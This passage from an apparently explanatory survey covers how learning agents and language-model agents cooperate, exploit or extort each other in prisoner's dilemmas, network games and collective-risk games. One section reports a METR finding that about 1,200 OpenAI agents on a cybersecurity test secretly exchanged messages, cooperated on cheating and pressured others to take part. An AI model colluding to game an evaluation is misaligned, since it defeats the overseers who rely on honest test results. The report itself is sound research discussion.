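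A naive agent 1 lowers both x and y, because cooperating reduces its payoff in either case. LOLA's extra term raises x and lowers y. If x, y and q all start at one half, the naive part of the update lowers x at a rate of 0.5 and the extra term raises it at a rate of 9η. If η is above 1/18, x rises while y falls, and agent 1 moves towards tit-for-tat. In a one-shot game, agent 1 cannot respond to its partner's move, so the extra term is zero and a LOLA agent learns to defect, as a naive agent does.

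Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents 50 times on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns each agent −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Naive learners averaged −1.98 and LOLA agents −1.06. By the researchers' measure, LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%, compared with 21% for naive learners. In repeated matching pennies, where naive learners failed to settle, LOLA agents nearly always reached the equilibrium, in which each agent plays heads half the time.

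The researchers also used neural networks in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins of both colours. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it takes, but its rival loses 2 points if the coin is the rival's colour. Naive learners took every coin they could. When LOLA agents had access to each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the parameters from the other agent's behaviour.

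LOLA also assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape its opponent without adapting to being shaped. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) gives an example in which this assumption makes LOLA agents move away from stable outcomes of the game.

### From extortion to cooperation

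An agent that can influence a naive learner can use an extortionate strategy, which makes cooperation the learner's best reply but gives the agent most of the benefit. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) describes one for the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The extortioner always defects after its partner defects. After its partner cooperates, the extortioner cooperates 69% of the time if both cooperated in that round and 54% of the time if only the partner did. A partner that always cooperates earns about 1.9 per round, while the extortioner earns about 3.7. A partner that always defects earns only 1, so a learner that cares only about its own reward ends up cooperating.

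People are harder to extort. In an experiment that McAvoy and colleagues re-analysed, participants played 60 rounds against this strategy without knowing their opponent was a computer. They cooperated about a third of the time at the start and at the end. Against a generous program that gave them the same financial incentive to cooperate, cooperation rose from 31% to 85%. The difference disappeared when participants knew they were playing a computer, which suggests they had been resisting unfair treatment by an opponent they believed was human.

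*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains how extortion can lead to cooperation. Each agent remembers a long series of games, during which its partner keeps learning, and a policy gradient raises the agent's total reward over the whole series. An action that lowers its reward now can therefore raise the total by changing what the partner learns. The agent does not need to know its partner's parameters or calculate the partner's next update.

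Agents trained in this way against naive learners learned to extort them. When two extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both ended up cooperating. In mixed groups, playing against naive learners gave agents a reason to stop defecting, and playing against each other gave them a reason to stop extorting. A group without naive learners kept defecting, because its members could not observe how a partner's learning responded to their behaviour.

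The same analysis explains why LOLA works. A LOLA agent models its opponent as a naive learner that starts from the opponent's current policy. When two LOLA agents look only a few learning steps ahead, the modeled learners still resemble the real opponents, and the agents cooperate. When they look many steps ahead, each tries to extort the other as if it were a naive learner, and both earn little.

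Cooperation also depends on how training weights the current game against later ones. Naive learners usually update after a batch of games, so an action in one game changes how they play in all the later ones. An earlier method gave too much weight to the current game, which led the whole group to defect. With the correct weighting, agents also cooperated in a more complex game about picking apples and cleaning a polluted river. They attacked each other less often and divided the cleaning more fairly than agents trained with earlier methods.

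Later work produced cooperation without a special training method. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies. Agents didn't know which kind of opponent they faced, so they learned to infer this during the game and adapt. Adapting during the game meant they could be extorted, as naive learners can, and the pressure to extort again led to cooperation.

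When the researchers removed the fixed opponents, the agents defected. They also defected when told at the start who their opponent was, because they no longer had to learn to adapt. A forecaster would therefore need to know whom the agents had trained with, as well as the payoffs and the algorithm. Weis and colleagues suggest that language models could learn to cooperate in the same way because they already adapt to their context and train on varied data. However, their experiments used small networks and a single game.

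*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested shaping on a language model with about 2 billion parameters. Two naive copies trained separately on the repeated prisoner's dilemma learned to defect. The researchers then gave one of them a running count of past outcomes and updated it only after its opponent had been updated several times. This agent learned to exploit its opponent in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and chicken (a version of the hawk-dove game). In the stag hunt, where the agents' interests are closer, shaping instead improved the outcome for both.

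### When learning rules compete

Evolutionary game theory can represent such foresight by treating the learning rule itself as the strategy. Foerster and colleagues' results for the prisoner's dilemma give the average reward per round for each pairing:

| Learner | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

LOLA earns more against either opponent, so under the replicator equation it would take over from any starting mixture. A more elaborate learner, which assumes its opponent uses LOLA, earned −1.17 against a LOLA agent. LOLA itself earns −1.04 against that opponent, so in this game an extra level of anticipation did not help.

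McAvoy and colleagues studied competition between learning rules more systematically. Their selfish learner repeatedly tries a small random change to its strategy and keeps it if its own payoff rises. They compared it with fairness-mediated team learning, which tries the same kind of change. When the two players currently earn similar amounts, this learner usually keeps changes that raise their combined payoff. When one earns much more, it usually keeps changes that narrow the gap. With the setting used for most of the prisoner's dilemma results, the learner prioritizes the combined payoff 61% of the time when the payoff gap is 0.1, but only 1% of the time when the gap is 0.3.

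The first experiments paired learners in a repeated game in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. Two selfish learners starting from random strategies ended up cooperating in only about 6% of runs and defecting in most of the others. Replacing one of them with a team learner led most pairs to cooperate. If both players begin by defecting, their payoffs are equal, so the team learner gives priority to the combined payoff and starts to cooperate occasionally. Once it cooperates more often after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects, cooperating can come to raise the selfish partner's payoff too. LOLA reaches a similar position by calculating its partner's next learning step, whereas the team learner only compares payoffs.

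The rule needs both goals, a high combined payoff and fairness. A learner with only the combined payoff as its goal tended to cooperate unconditionally, and its selfish partner exploited it. When fairness was the only goal, payoffs were equal but low.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the two rules compete under the replicator equation, using the average payoff each rule earned after a given number of learning steps. The outcome depended on how long the learners had before selection acted. With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning took over, because selfish learners exploited team learners before the team learners could change the selfish learners' behaviour. With somewhat more steps, either rule could persist once it was common. After about 60 steps, team learning took over from any mixture that contained it.

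In every game, a selfish learner earned at least as much as the team learner it was paired with. Selfish learners could still die out, because they did badly against each other, while team learners did well with both types.

With enough learning steps, team learning also took over in the stag hunt and in every version of the prisoner's dilemma that the researchers tried, including one where the players do best by taking turns to cooperate. It took over in the snowdrift game (which ranks its payoffs like the hawk-dove game) if mutual cooperation earns more than taking turns. Selfish learning could survive in the snowdrift game if taking turns earns more, and in the hero game, where both players gain if they choose different actions but disagree about who should do which. In both cases, selfish learners tend to reach the highest combined payoff, though they may divide it unfairly. The replicator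 equation depends only on average payoffs, so fairness alone gives team learners no advantage.

These results contradict the common assumption that selection always favours agents that pursue only their own reward, but they don't show that it will favour fair-minded AI. In the model, players keep the same partner while they learn, whereas an AI agent that changes partners every few minutes may never reach the 60th step with any of them. A team learner must also be able to judge how a change in its strategy would affect its partner's payoff. The evolutionary analysis covers only two rules, so a third might invade a population of team learners.

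### Programs that read each other

If agents can read each other's code, they can cooperate even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The two programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then defect. Game theorists call such a pair a program equilibrium. This version is fragile, because even an extra space in one program's code would prevent cooperation. Programs that work out how another program will behave could be more robust.

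In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing whether language models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They showed models 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code.

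In the main experiment, all the agents ran on Kimi-K2, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They wrote Python programs to play either the repeated prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, and rewrote them for ten stages. Before each rewrite, an agent saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, and its new program could read the opponent's code during play. The researchers gave the agents one of three instructions:

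- maximise your payoff
- maximise your payoff without deceiving or exploiting the opponent
- maximise your payoff, using deception where it helps

The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often but did not earn substantially more than their opponents. All three types generally did best when paired with a cooperative agent. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two, because their programs often included defences.

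Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the measured payoffs into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture. The researchers suggest that cooperative agents did better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit-for-tat is simple to write, while cooperating in the Coin Game requires code that accounts for positions and movement.

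The three types differ only in their instructions, so this calculation describes which instructions would spread if users copied the ones that earned more. It is weaker evidence about transparency, because the programs used the opponent's code much less after the first stage. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and relied on the history of play, which players can see in any repeated game, so much of the cooperation may have come from ordinary reciprocity. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier study by Hutter, in which reinforcement learners that could see each other's policies did not learn to cooperate.

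### Meeting one's own type

Evolutionary models have a standard way to represent agents that often meet their own copies. Suppose that with probability r an agent's partner is certain to be of its own type, and that otherwise the partner is a random member of the population. As before, cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 3. If a share x of the population cooperates, the average payoffs are:

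cooperator: 3[r + (1 − r)x] − 1

defector: 3(1 − r)x

The difference is 3r − 1 for any x, so cooperators do better than defectors when r is greater than one third. With r = 0.5 and 10% cooperators, for example, a cooperator earns 0.65 and a defector 0.15. With r = 0.2, a cooperator loses 0.16 and a defector earns 0.24. In general, cooperators do better when r times the benefit exceeds the cost. Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule and use it to explain why animals help relatives, which are likely to carry the same genes.

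In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the condition also depends on how common cooperators are. They can spread from a small number when r is above one third, but can take over completely only when r is above one half. Between these values, cooperators and defectors coexist.

A model's market share should not be treated as r, because switching to cooperation can leave its copies better off than before but worse off than their rivals. Suppose one model runs 60% of all agents, partners meet at random and everyone defects. If all copies of that model switch to cooperation, each meets another copy 60% of the time and earns 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 instead of zero. Agents running other models now earn 1.8, because they receive the same help without giving any. A company choosing a policy for all its copies might still prefer cooperation, but under the replicator equation its model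 would lose share to its rivals. Cooperators can increase their share only if they meet other cooperators more often than defectors do.

### Why shared weights don't lead to cooperation by themselves

Ordinary policy gradient training can make copies of a model less likely to cooperate with each other, even though they share the same weights. Suppose two copies play the same game once and each cooperates with probability p. Each earns 3p − p = 2p on average, so both would gain if p rose, but training lowers p.

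This happens because of how training assigns credit. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two copies' probabilities of cooperating, although they are always equal. The first copy's reward is 3p₂ − p₁. If training credits this reward only to the first copy's own actions, it treats p₂ as fixed, as a naive learner does in Foerster and colleagues' equations. With p₂ fixed, the reward falls at a rate of 1 as p₁ rises. The same is true for the second copy, so both updates push the shared weights towards defection, even though the copies would earn more if they cooperated.

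Cooperation also earns less in the training data, by 1 on average, because the two copies choose their actions by separate random draws. Each is as likely to cooperate when its partner defects as when its partner cooperates. Training therefore makes cooperation less common. Recognising each other as copies would not help, because each would still learn that defecting against its partner earns more.

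Either of two changes would reverse the result. A developer could credit each action with both copies' combined reward. Cooperating would then lower one copy's reward by 1 and raise the other's by 3, so training would make it more common. Alternatively, the copies could use the same random draw, so that they always act alike. Each would then earn 2 by cooperating and nothing by defecting, so training would lead to cooperation even if it credited each copy only with its own reward. If they shared a draw in only a fraction r of games, cooperating would earn 3r − 1 more than defecting, so the threshold would again be one third. The result depends on whether the copies' choices are correlated in the training data, and having the same weights doesn't guarantee that they are.

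Copies can still learn to cooperate in repeated games, as in Bertrand and colleagues' proof about self-play, because each copy's move affects what its partner does next. Selection between finished models could also favour cooperation. If a developer tested two models by having each play its own copies, the cooperative one would earn 2 and the other nothing. An evolutionary model with a high r may describe this kind of selection well and still be wrong about training.

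### Agents that gave up their own tasks

AI agents have sacrificed their own success for a group in at least one documented case. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages and began to cooperate on cheating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that some agents volunteered for experiments that put their own tasks at risk but could give the others useful information. Several ended their own runs this way. METR also found that some agents recruited others and put considerable pressure on them to take part.

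The cases show that agents do not always put their own task first, contrary to what a simple model of selfish players would assume. They are weaker evidence that agents will make sacrifices to help others, because many of the agents had impossible tasks, and recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left. Such agents may have given up almost nothing by helping.

METR did not study how the behaviour arose in training, so the cases don't show that selection or shared weights produced it. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three hypotheses from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. The agents may have given in to pressure because developers train models to be agreeable, they may have picked up self-sacrifice from human writing, or their training may have rewarded groups for shared success. Only the last involves the kind of pooled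 reward that would make copies learn to cooperate, and testing it would require knowing how OpenAI assigned rewards during training.

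## Does network structure help learning agents cooperate?

Evolutionary game theory predicts that cooperators who would die out in a well-mixed population can survive if agents interact only with their neighbours. This effect, called network reciprocity, usually depends on agents copying neighbours who earn more. Agents that learn only from their own rewards often don't benefit from network structure, although some do when cooperation is very productive and each agent has few neighbours.

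### How clusters and hubs protect cooperators

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May showed that cooperators on a grid could hold out against defectors by forming clusters, as *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) recounts. Suppose each agent plays its four neighbours and makes the same move with all of them. Two cooperators earn 7 each, a defector earns 10 from a cooperator, who gets nothing, and two defectors earn nothing. These are the payoffs that Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, gave to human players. If cooperators fill one side of the grid and defectors the other, with a straight border between them, earnings depend on position:

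| Agent | Earns per round | Would earn if it alone switched |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator behind the border | 28 | 40 |
| Cooperator at the border | 21 | 30 |
| Defector at the border | 10 | 7 |
| Defector behind the border | 0 | 0 |

A defector at the border of a cluster of cooperators earns 10, while the cooperator next to it earns 21. If agents copy their highest-earning neighbour, the defector starts to cooperate. The cooperator at the border doesn't switch, because the cooperator behind it earns 28. The cluster therefore grows. Cooperators have to start as a group, since a lone cooperator earns nothing and soon copies one of the defectors around it. A lone defector among cooperators earns 40, so defection can spread from there.

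The last column of the table shows why the mechanism depends on copying. The defector at the border would lose 3 if it alone switched to cooperating. Its cooperating neighbour earns 21 because three other cooperators surround it. An agent that copies a neighbour that earns more will therefore cooperate, but one that works out what each move would earn in its own position will keep defecting.

Hubs, agents with far more neighbours than most, can also protect cooperation. In scale-free networks, a small number of agents are hubs and most have only a few links. With the same payoffs, a cooperating hub with 16 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, earns 56. A defector with three neighbours can earn at most 30, so it tends to copy the hub, which then earns still more. A defecting hub would earn 80 at first, but as its neighbours copied it, its earnings would fall towards zero. *Population Structure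 Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* reports public goods simulations in which agents copied neighbours according to payoff differences. Cooperation came to dominate scale-free networks but not regular ones.

Hubs have this influence only because agents compare total earnings. The cooperating hub earns 3.5 per neighbour, so its advantage disappears if agents compare averages. It also disappears if agents lose some payoff for each game they join, according to *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*. Even a small change to the copying rule can reverse the ranking of networks. In *Emergence of Cooperation in Non-scale-free Networks* (2014), random networks and small-world networks (mostly local links plus a few long-range shortcuts) had more cooperation than scale-free ones when agents took past payoffs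 into account.

### Seven update rules on the same networks

*How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Cimini and Sánchez, 2014) tested seven update rules on six populations. Four had 1,000 agents with an average of ten neighbours: a well-mixed population with new random links every round, a fixed random network, a lattice and a scale-free network. The other two used real networks, one of email contacts among 1,133 members of a Spanish university and one of links among 10,679 users of the encryption program PGP.

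Each agent had a probability of cooperating, initially set at random. Under four of the rules, agents compared payoffs with their neighbours: proportional imitation (the copying rule in Schlag's result on the replicator equation), the Fermi rule, a death-birth rule modelled on the Moran process, and "imitate the best". Under the voter model, agents copied a random neighbour regardless of its payoff. Under best response, an agent moved its probability one small step towards the move that would have earned more against its neighbours' last moves. The seventh rule was a form of reinforcement learning from the Bush–Mosteller family, in which an agent tends to repeat a move that earned more than an aspiration level and to avoid one that earned less.

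The table gives the long-run results when mutual cooperation earned 1, mutual defection 0, defecting against a cooperator 1.5 and cooperating against a defector −0.5:

| Update rule | Compares payoffs with neighbours? | Long-run cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation; Fermi rule with strong selection | Yes | Usually none, but some on networks with hubs |
| Death-birth; imitate the best | Yes | Survives on fixed networks, not in the well-mixed population |
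| Voter model | No | About half on average, on every network |
| Best response | No | None on any network |
| Reinforcement learning with a medium aspiration level | No | 30–40% on every network |

The network mattered only under the four rules that compare payoffs. It could not matter under best response, because defection earns more whatever the neighbours do. The same reasoning applies to a policy gradient agent that has no memory of earlier rounds and is trained on immediate rewards.

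The reinforcement learners kept cooperating because they didn't compare their two moves directly. Mutual defection gave them less than they aspired to, so they kept trying to cooperate. When agents aspired to more than mutual cooperation could give them, cooperation settled near 50%, again on every network. The network also made no difference when aspirations adapted to past earnings.

Cimini and Sánchez conclude that network reciprocity is absent in general when agents ignore their neighbours' payoffs. Their simulations support this for three such rules but don't prove it for every learning method. In particular, the simulations didn't include learners that estimate future reward, such as Q-learners.

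### People on networks

Large experiments with people gave results much like those of the reinforcement learners. In 2012, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had 625 people play on a lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 play on a network with 2 to 16 neighbours each. The payoffs were those in the border example, for which imitation models predicted high cooperation. But according to *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), cooperation fell from about 60% to about 35% on both networks.

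In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed the decisions of 400 people in another experiment. Fifteen groups played on a fixed lattice, and in ten others the neighbours changed after every interaction. The fixed lattice did not promote cooperation in this experiment either.

The players' decisions suggest why. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) reviews four experiments on networks of at least 100 people and finds that players responded to their neighbours' actions but did not copy neighbours who earned more, even though they could see those earnings. After cooperating, people were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated, but after defecting they mostly ignored what their neighbours did. Researchers call this moody conditional cooperation. In the 2012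 simulations of *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, populations that included such players cooperated no more on a network than when well-mixed.

In a companion paper, *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014), Cimini and Sánchez applied the same seven update rules to agents that already played some version of this strategy. Only reinforcement learning produced stable versions of the strategy like those human players used, with cooperation around 30% on every network. Reinforcement learning is therefore a plausible account of how people learn in these games, but Zheng and colleagues caution that other models of imperfectly rational learning might reproduce the same patterns.

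### When structure does help learners

At least one human experiment found that networks do make a difference. In 2014, Rand and colleagues placed people on rings where each player had two, four or six neighbours. Cooperation became established when its benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, was greater than the number of neighbours, k. Evolutionary theorists had derived the same condition for imitation with weak selection.

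Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, showed that agents can produce this pattern without comparing payoffs. They simulated 100 Bush–Mosteller learners, also the type used above, on a ring. The learners either kept the same neighbours or were shuffled to new positions after each round. Keeping the same neighbours increased cooperation only when the benefit was large and each learner had few neighbours.

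The aspiration level explains much of this. Suppose an agent has two neighbours and aspires to an average payoff of 1 per neighbour. When it cooperates, it loses 1 for each neighbour, and each neighbour gains a benefit of 6. If one neighbour also cooperates, the agent gains 6 and loses 2, an average of 2 per neighbour. This exceeds its aspiration, so it becomes more likely to cooperate again. Two adjacent cooperators on a fixed ring can therefore keep reinforcing each other, while shuffling separates them. If the benefit is only 2, the same agent averages zero and becomes less likely to cooperate. Even with two cooperating neighbours it only reaches its aspiration, so cooperation is not reinforced. With six neighbours and a benefit of 6, cooperation is reinforced only if at least three neighbours cooperate, so a single pair cannot sustain itself.

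These learners benefit from meeting the same partners again, which is closer to reciprocity than to the spread of a successful strategy. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* similarly proposes that humans cooperate on sparse networks because people with few, stable partners can reward and punish those partners.

The results don't contradict those of Cimini and Sánchez, because the assumptions differ. The game in the table above has a benefit only three times the cost, well below the average number of neighbours in every network Cimini and Sánchez used. They also measured long-run cooperation among agents that began at about 50%, whereas Ezaki and Masuda mostly averaged over the first 25 rounds for agents that initially intended to cooperate 80% of the time. Some of the fixed ring's advantage could therefore be a slower decline in cooperation.

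Network structure can also matter when agents have low aspirations. In their companion paper, Cimini and Sánchez found that if agents are satisfied with mutual defection, cooperation can survive in clusters on fixed networks but disappears in a well-mixed population. They doubt that real players would have such low aspirations.

Whether network structure helps Q-learners cooperate depends on further conditions. In the previous comparison of public goods games on a grid, cooperating Q-learners were scattered instead of clustered, so they weren't relying on Nowak and May's mechanism. But Zheng and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues in which Q-learners did benefit from spatial structure, as long as each agent interacted and learned within overlapping local neighbourhoods. In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026), the reward combined game payoffs with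 reputation, which gave clusters of cooperators an advantage at their borders. Cooperation rose with the weight on reputation, but the gain vanished when the learning rate was very low or the discount factor very high. Adding reputation to the reward also changes the game the agents are playing, so the result is weak evidence that a network alone would help.

### Language models in the human experiment

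Han, Battu and colleagues (2024), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, repeated Rand and colleagues' ring experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced. Each group consisted of eight or 25 copies of one model, instructed to pretend to be human. In groups of 25, GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whether or not the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbours. In groups of eight, GPT-4 cooperated more when its partners changed than when they stayed the same, the reverse of the human pattern.

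A larger replication used newer models and the networks from the 2012 experiment. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, first ran nine open-weight models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and SmolLM families on the lattice of 625. The prompts called the moves "green" and "brown" so that the models would be less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma. With identical payoffs and neighbours, the models cooperated at very different rates. The researchers chose a version of Llama 4 for the rest of the study because its results were closest to the human ones. Average cooperation was:

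| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 29.1% |
| Varied number of neighbours, fixed | 40.5% | 31.4% |
| Lattice, neighbours change each round | 29.2% | 23.8% |
| Varied number of neighbours, changing each round | 32.2% | 36.1% |

On the fixed networks, Llama 4's cooperation declined early and then levelled off, as it did among people, and the shape of the network made little difference. The researchers selected the model because its overall level of cooperation on the lattice matched people's, so that match is weak evidence of similarity. The similar results on the two fixed networks are more informative because the researchers didn't use them to select the model.

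People and Llama 4 differed much more in individual behaviour. On the lattice, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 17 percentage points among people but only 7 among copies of Llama 4. After defecting on the fixed lattice, Llama 4 also became less likely to cooperate as more of its neighbours cooperated, the opposite of the human trend. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that moved at random brought some results closer to the human data but did not remove this difference.

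The experiment doesn't fully test the hub mechanism. Agents saw their neighbours' earnings divided by their number of neighbours, which hides the advantage that makes imitators copy hubs. An imitation model given the same information might also predict little difference between the two networks. The analysis of individual behaviour looked at how agents responded to their neighbours' actions, so it's unclear whether neighbours' earnings also influenced Llama 4.

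### NetworkGames and the role of hubs

In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) placed 50 agents, each running on a small Llama model, in several kinds of network and gave them Myers–Briggs personalities. Agents saw how their neighbours had acted but not what those neighbours had earned, and could treat each neighbour differently. In the main 20-round runs, both agents cooperated on 48% of links in a regular network (where every agent had four neighbours), 42% in a scale-free network, and 37% in a small-world network with many shortcuts.

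The regular network also came first in two repetitions with different random seeds, but its result ranged from 48% to 65%, which is more than the best and worst networks differed in any single repetition. Qiu attributes the regular network's success to tightly knit local clusters that shortcuts break up. The study's measurements don't support this explanation, because the regular network had the lowest clustering. Only 9% of the possible links between an agent's neighbours existed there, compared with 34% in the small-world network with few shortcuts.

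The hubs had a larger effect. When Qiu gave the best-connected tenth of agents in a scale-free network a cooperative personality, mutual cooperation rose from 44% to 68%. It fell to 28% when those agents had a domineering, goal-driven personality instead. This resembles the evolutionary prediction about hubs, but the cause is different. The agents' personalities were fixed, so agents could not switch to a hub's strategy when it earned more. Hubs also take part in a large share of links, so changing these five agents changes the measured rate even before any other agent responds.

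Neighbours did influence one another in other ways. When Qiu removed information about how neighbours had acted, cooperation fell from about 45% to about 25%, whereas removing the history of play with each partner made little difference. A network can therefore affect language model agents by determining whose behaviour they see. Predicting whether this will raise or lower cooperation requires knowing how a particular model responds to what it sees, which can't be worked out from the payoffs.

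### Studies in which strategies evolve

*NetworkGames* and the replications of human experiments used fixed models that reacted to events within a game. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, is closer to the original theory because its strategies evolved. Fifty GPT-4o agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on various networks, following strategies written as prompts in English, French or Hindi. The prompts replicated and mutated over 100 generations.

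Cooperation persisted in every language and on every network tested, and was highest on scale-free networks. It fluctuated widely when every agent was linked to every other, or when all were linked only to one central agent. French-language populations were the most volatile, and Hindi-language ones drifted towards defection.

The abstract reports that prompts that cooperated more had higher fitness on most networks, but it doesn't specify how fitness affected which prompts were copied. If prompts that earned more were copied more, the researchers built in the payoff comparison that network reciprocity requires. The success of scale-free networks would then confirm that imitation models can work when strategies are written in ordinary language, but it would not show that language model agents copy higher earners without being made to.

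Mutation alone could also produce some of these trends, because a language model that rewrites prompts may tend to make them more or less cooperative regardless of what they earned. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this with a neutral condition, in which prompts change without selection. A similar control for each language would help show whether the Hindi prompts drifted because defectors earned more or because of how GPT-4o rewrites Hindi.

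de Curtò and de Zarzà, in *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, state openly that they built in copying. Each of their 40 agents adjusted its tendency to cooperate by combining the Fermi rule, reinforcement from its own payoffs and advice from a language model. Cooperation peaked at 80%, and it recovered within eight steps after the researchers forced 15% of agents to defect. When the language model alone determined the updates, cooperation levelled off at 55% and did not respond to the disruption. This comparison removed copying and reinforcement together, so it can't separate their effects.

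Their small-world networks produced the most cooperation, whereas scale-free networks did in the ICML study and a regular network did in the main NetworkGames experiment. These results could all be correct, because the studies used different models and rules. But a designer can't rely on a general ranking to choose a network.

The arrangement of neighbours can help cooperators in the way Nowak and May described only under some update rules. If businesses copy the prompts of trading partners who earn more, an imitation model on the actual trading network is a reasonable starting point. If each business instead trains its agent on that agent's own rewards, the same network gives no reason to expect clusters of cooperators to spread. Cooperation may still survive if each agent deals repeatedly with a few partners and gains much more from their help than it loses by helping them, but a forecaster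 would then need a model of reciprocity between those partners.

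## Do language model agents respond to payoffs as the models assume?

Language model agents often respond weakly to payoffs, and sometimes to features of the payoffs that shouldn't matter. A reinforcement learner's rewards change its policy, and an imitator copies whoever earned more. A language model agent with fixed weights does neither, so payoffs affect its behaviour only if they are in its prompt and it takes them into account. Selection could still favour the models that earn more, but which model wins can depend on how selection works and even on one extra agent in the population.

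### A shared target with adjustable risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on the collective-risk dilemma, a game that Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008 to study how groups deal with climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p.

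A player's fair share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. If everyone contributes this much, each player keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody contributes, each player ends with 40 × (1 − p) units on average, where p is the risk. That is 36 units when the risk is 10% and 4 when it is 90%. The two plans are equally good when the risk is 50%. A group that cares only about its average payoff does best by contributing nothing when the risk is below 50% and exactly 120 units when it is above 50%.

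Contributing nothing is a Nash equilibrium at any risk below 100%, because one player can contribute at most 40, which is not enough to reach the target alone. At 50% risk or higher, contributing the fair share is also an equilibrium, since a player who contributes nothing instead makes the group miss the target and expects to keep no more than 20. Higher risk can therefore turn a game in which free-riding always earns more into a coordination problem, and evolutionary models predict that contributions will depend on the risk. Human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

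The researchers chose one model from each of five companies, of the kind a business might use to run many agents: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. The models played 3,950 games. The table shows the average total contribution per agent when six copies of one model played together, first with the usual prompt and then with a prompt that stated a selfish goal:

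| | Usual prompt, no risk | 10% risk | 90% risk | Selfish goal, no risk | 10% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
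| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the usual prompt, every model except Grok contributed about the fair share at every positive risk level. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed even when there was no risk, although this lowered the agent's own payoff and helped nobody. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only when there was some risk, but it gave about the same amount whether the risk was small or large.

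Across all risk levels, the five models lost 42% of the payoff they could have earned. Grok's groups usually had 120 units in the pool by round seven, and each agent then added another 13 on average. Qwen's agents typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so their groups reached the target in 2 of 110 games. They would have reached it in all 110 if every agent had contributed the same amount in the tenth round as in the ninth.

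### What a stated goal changed

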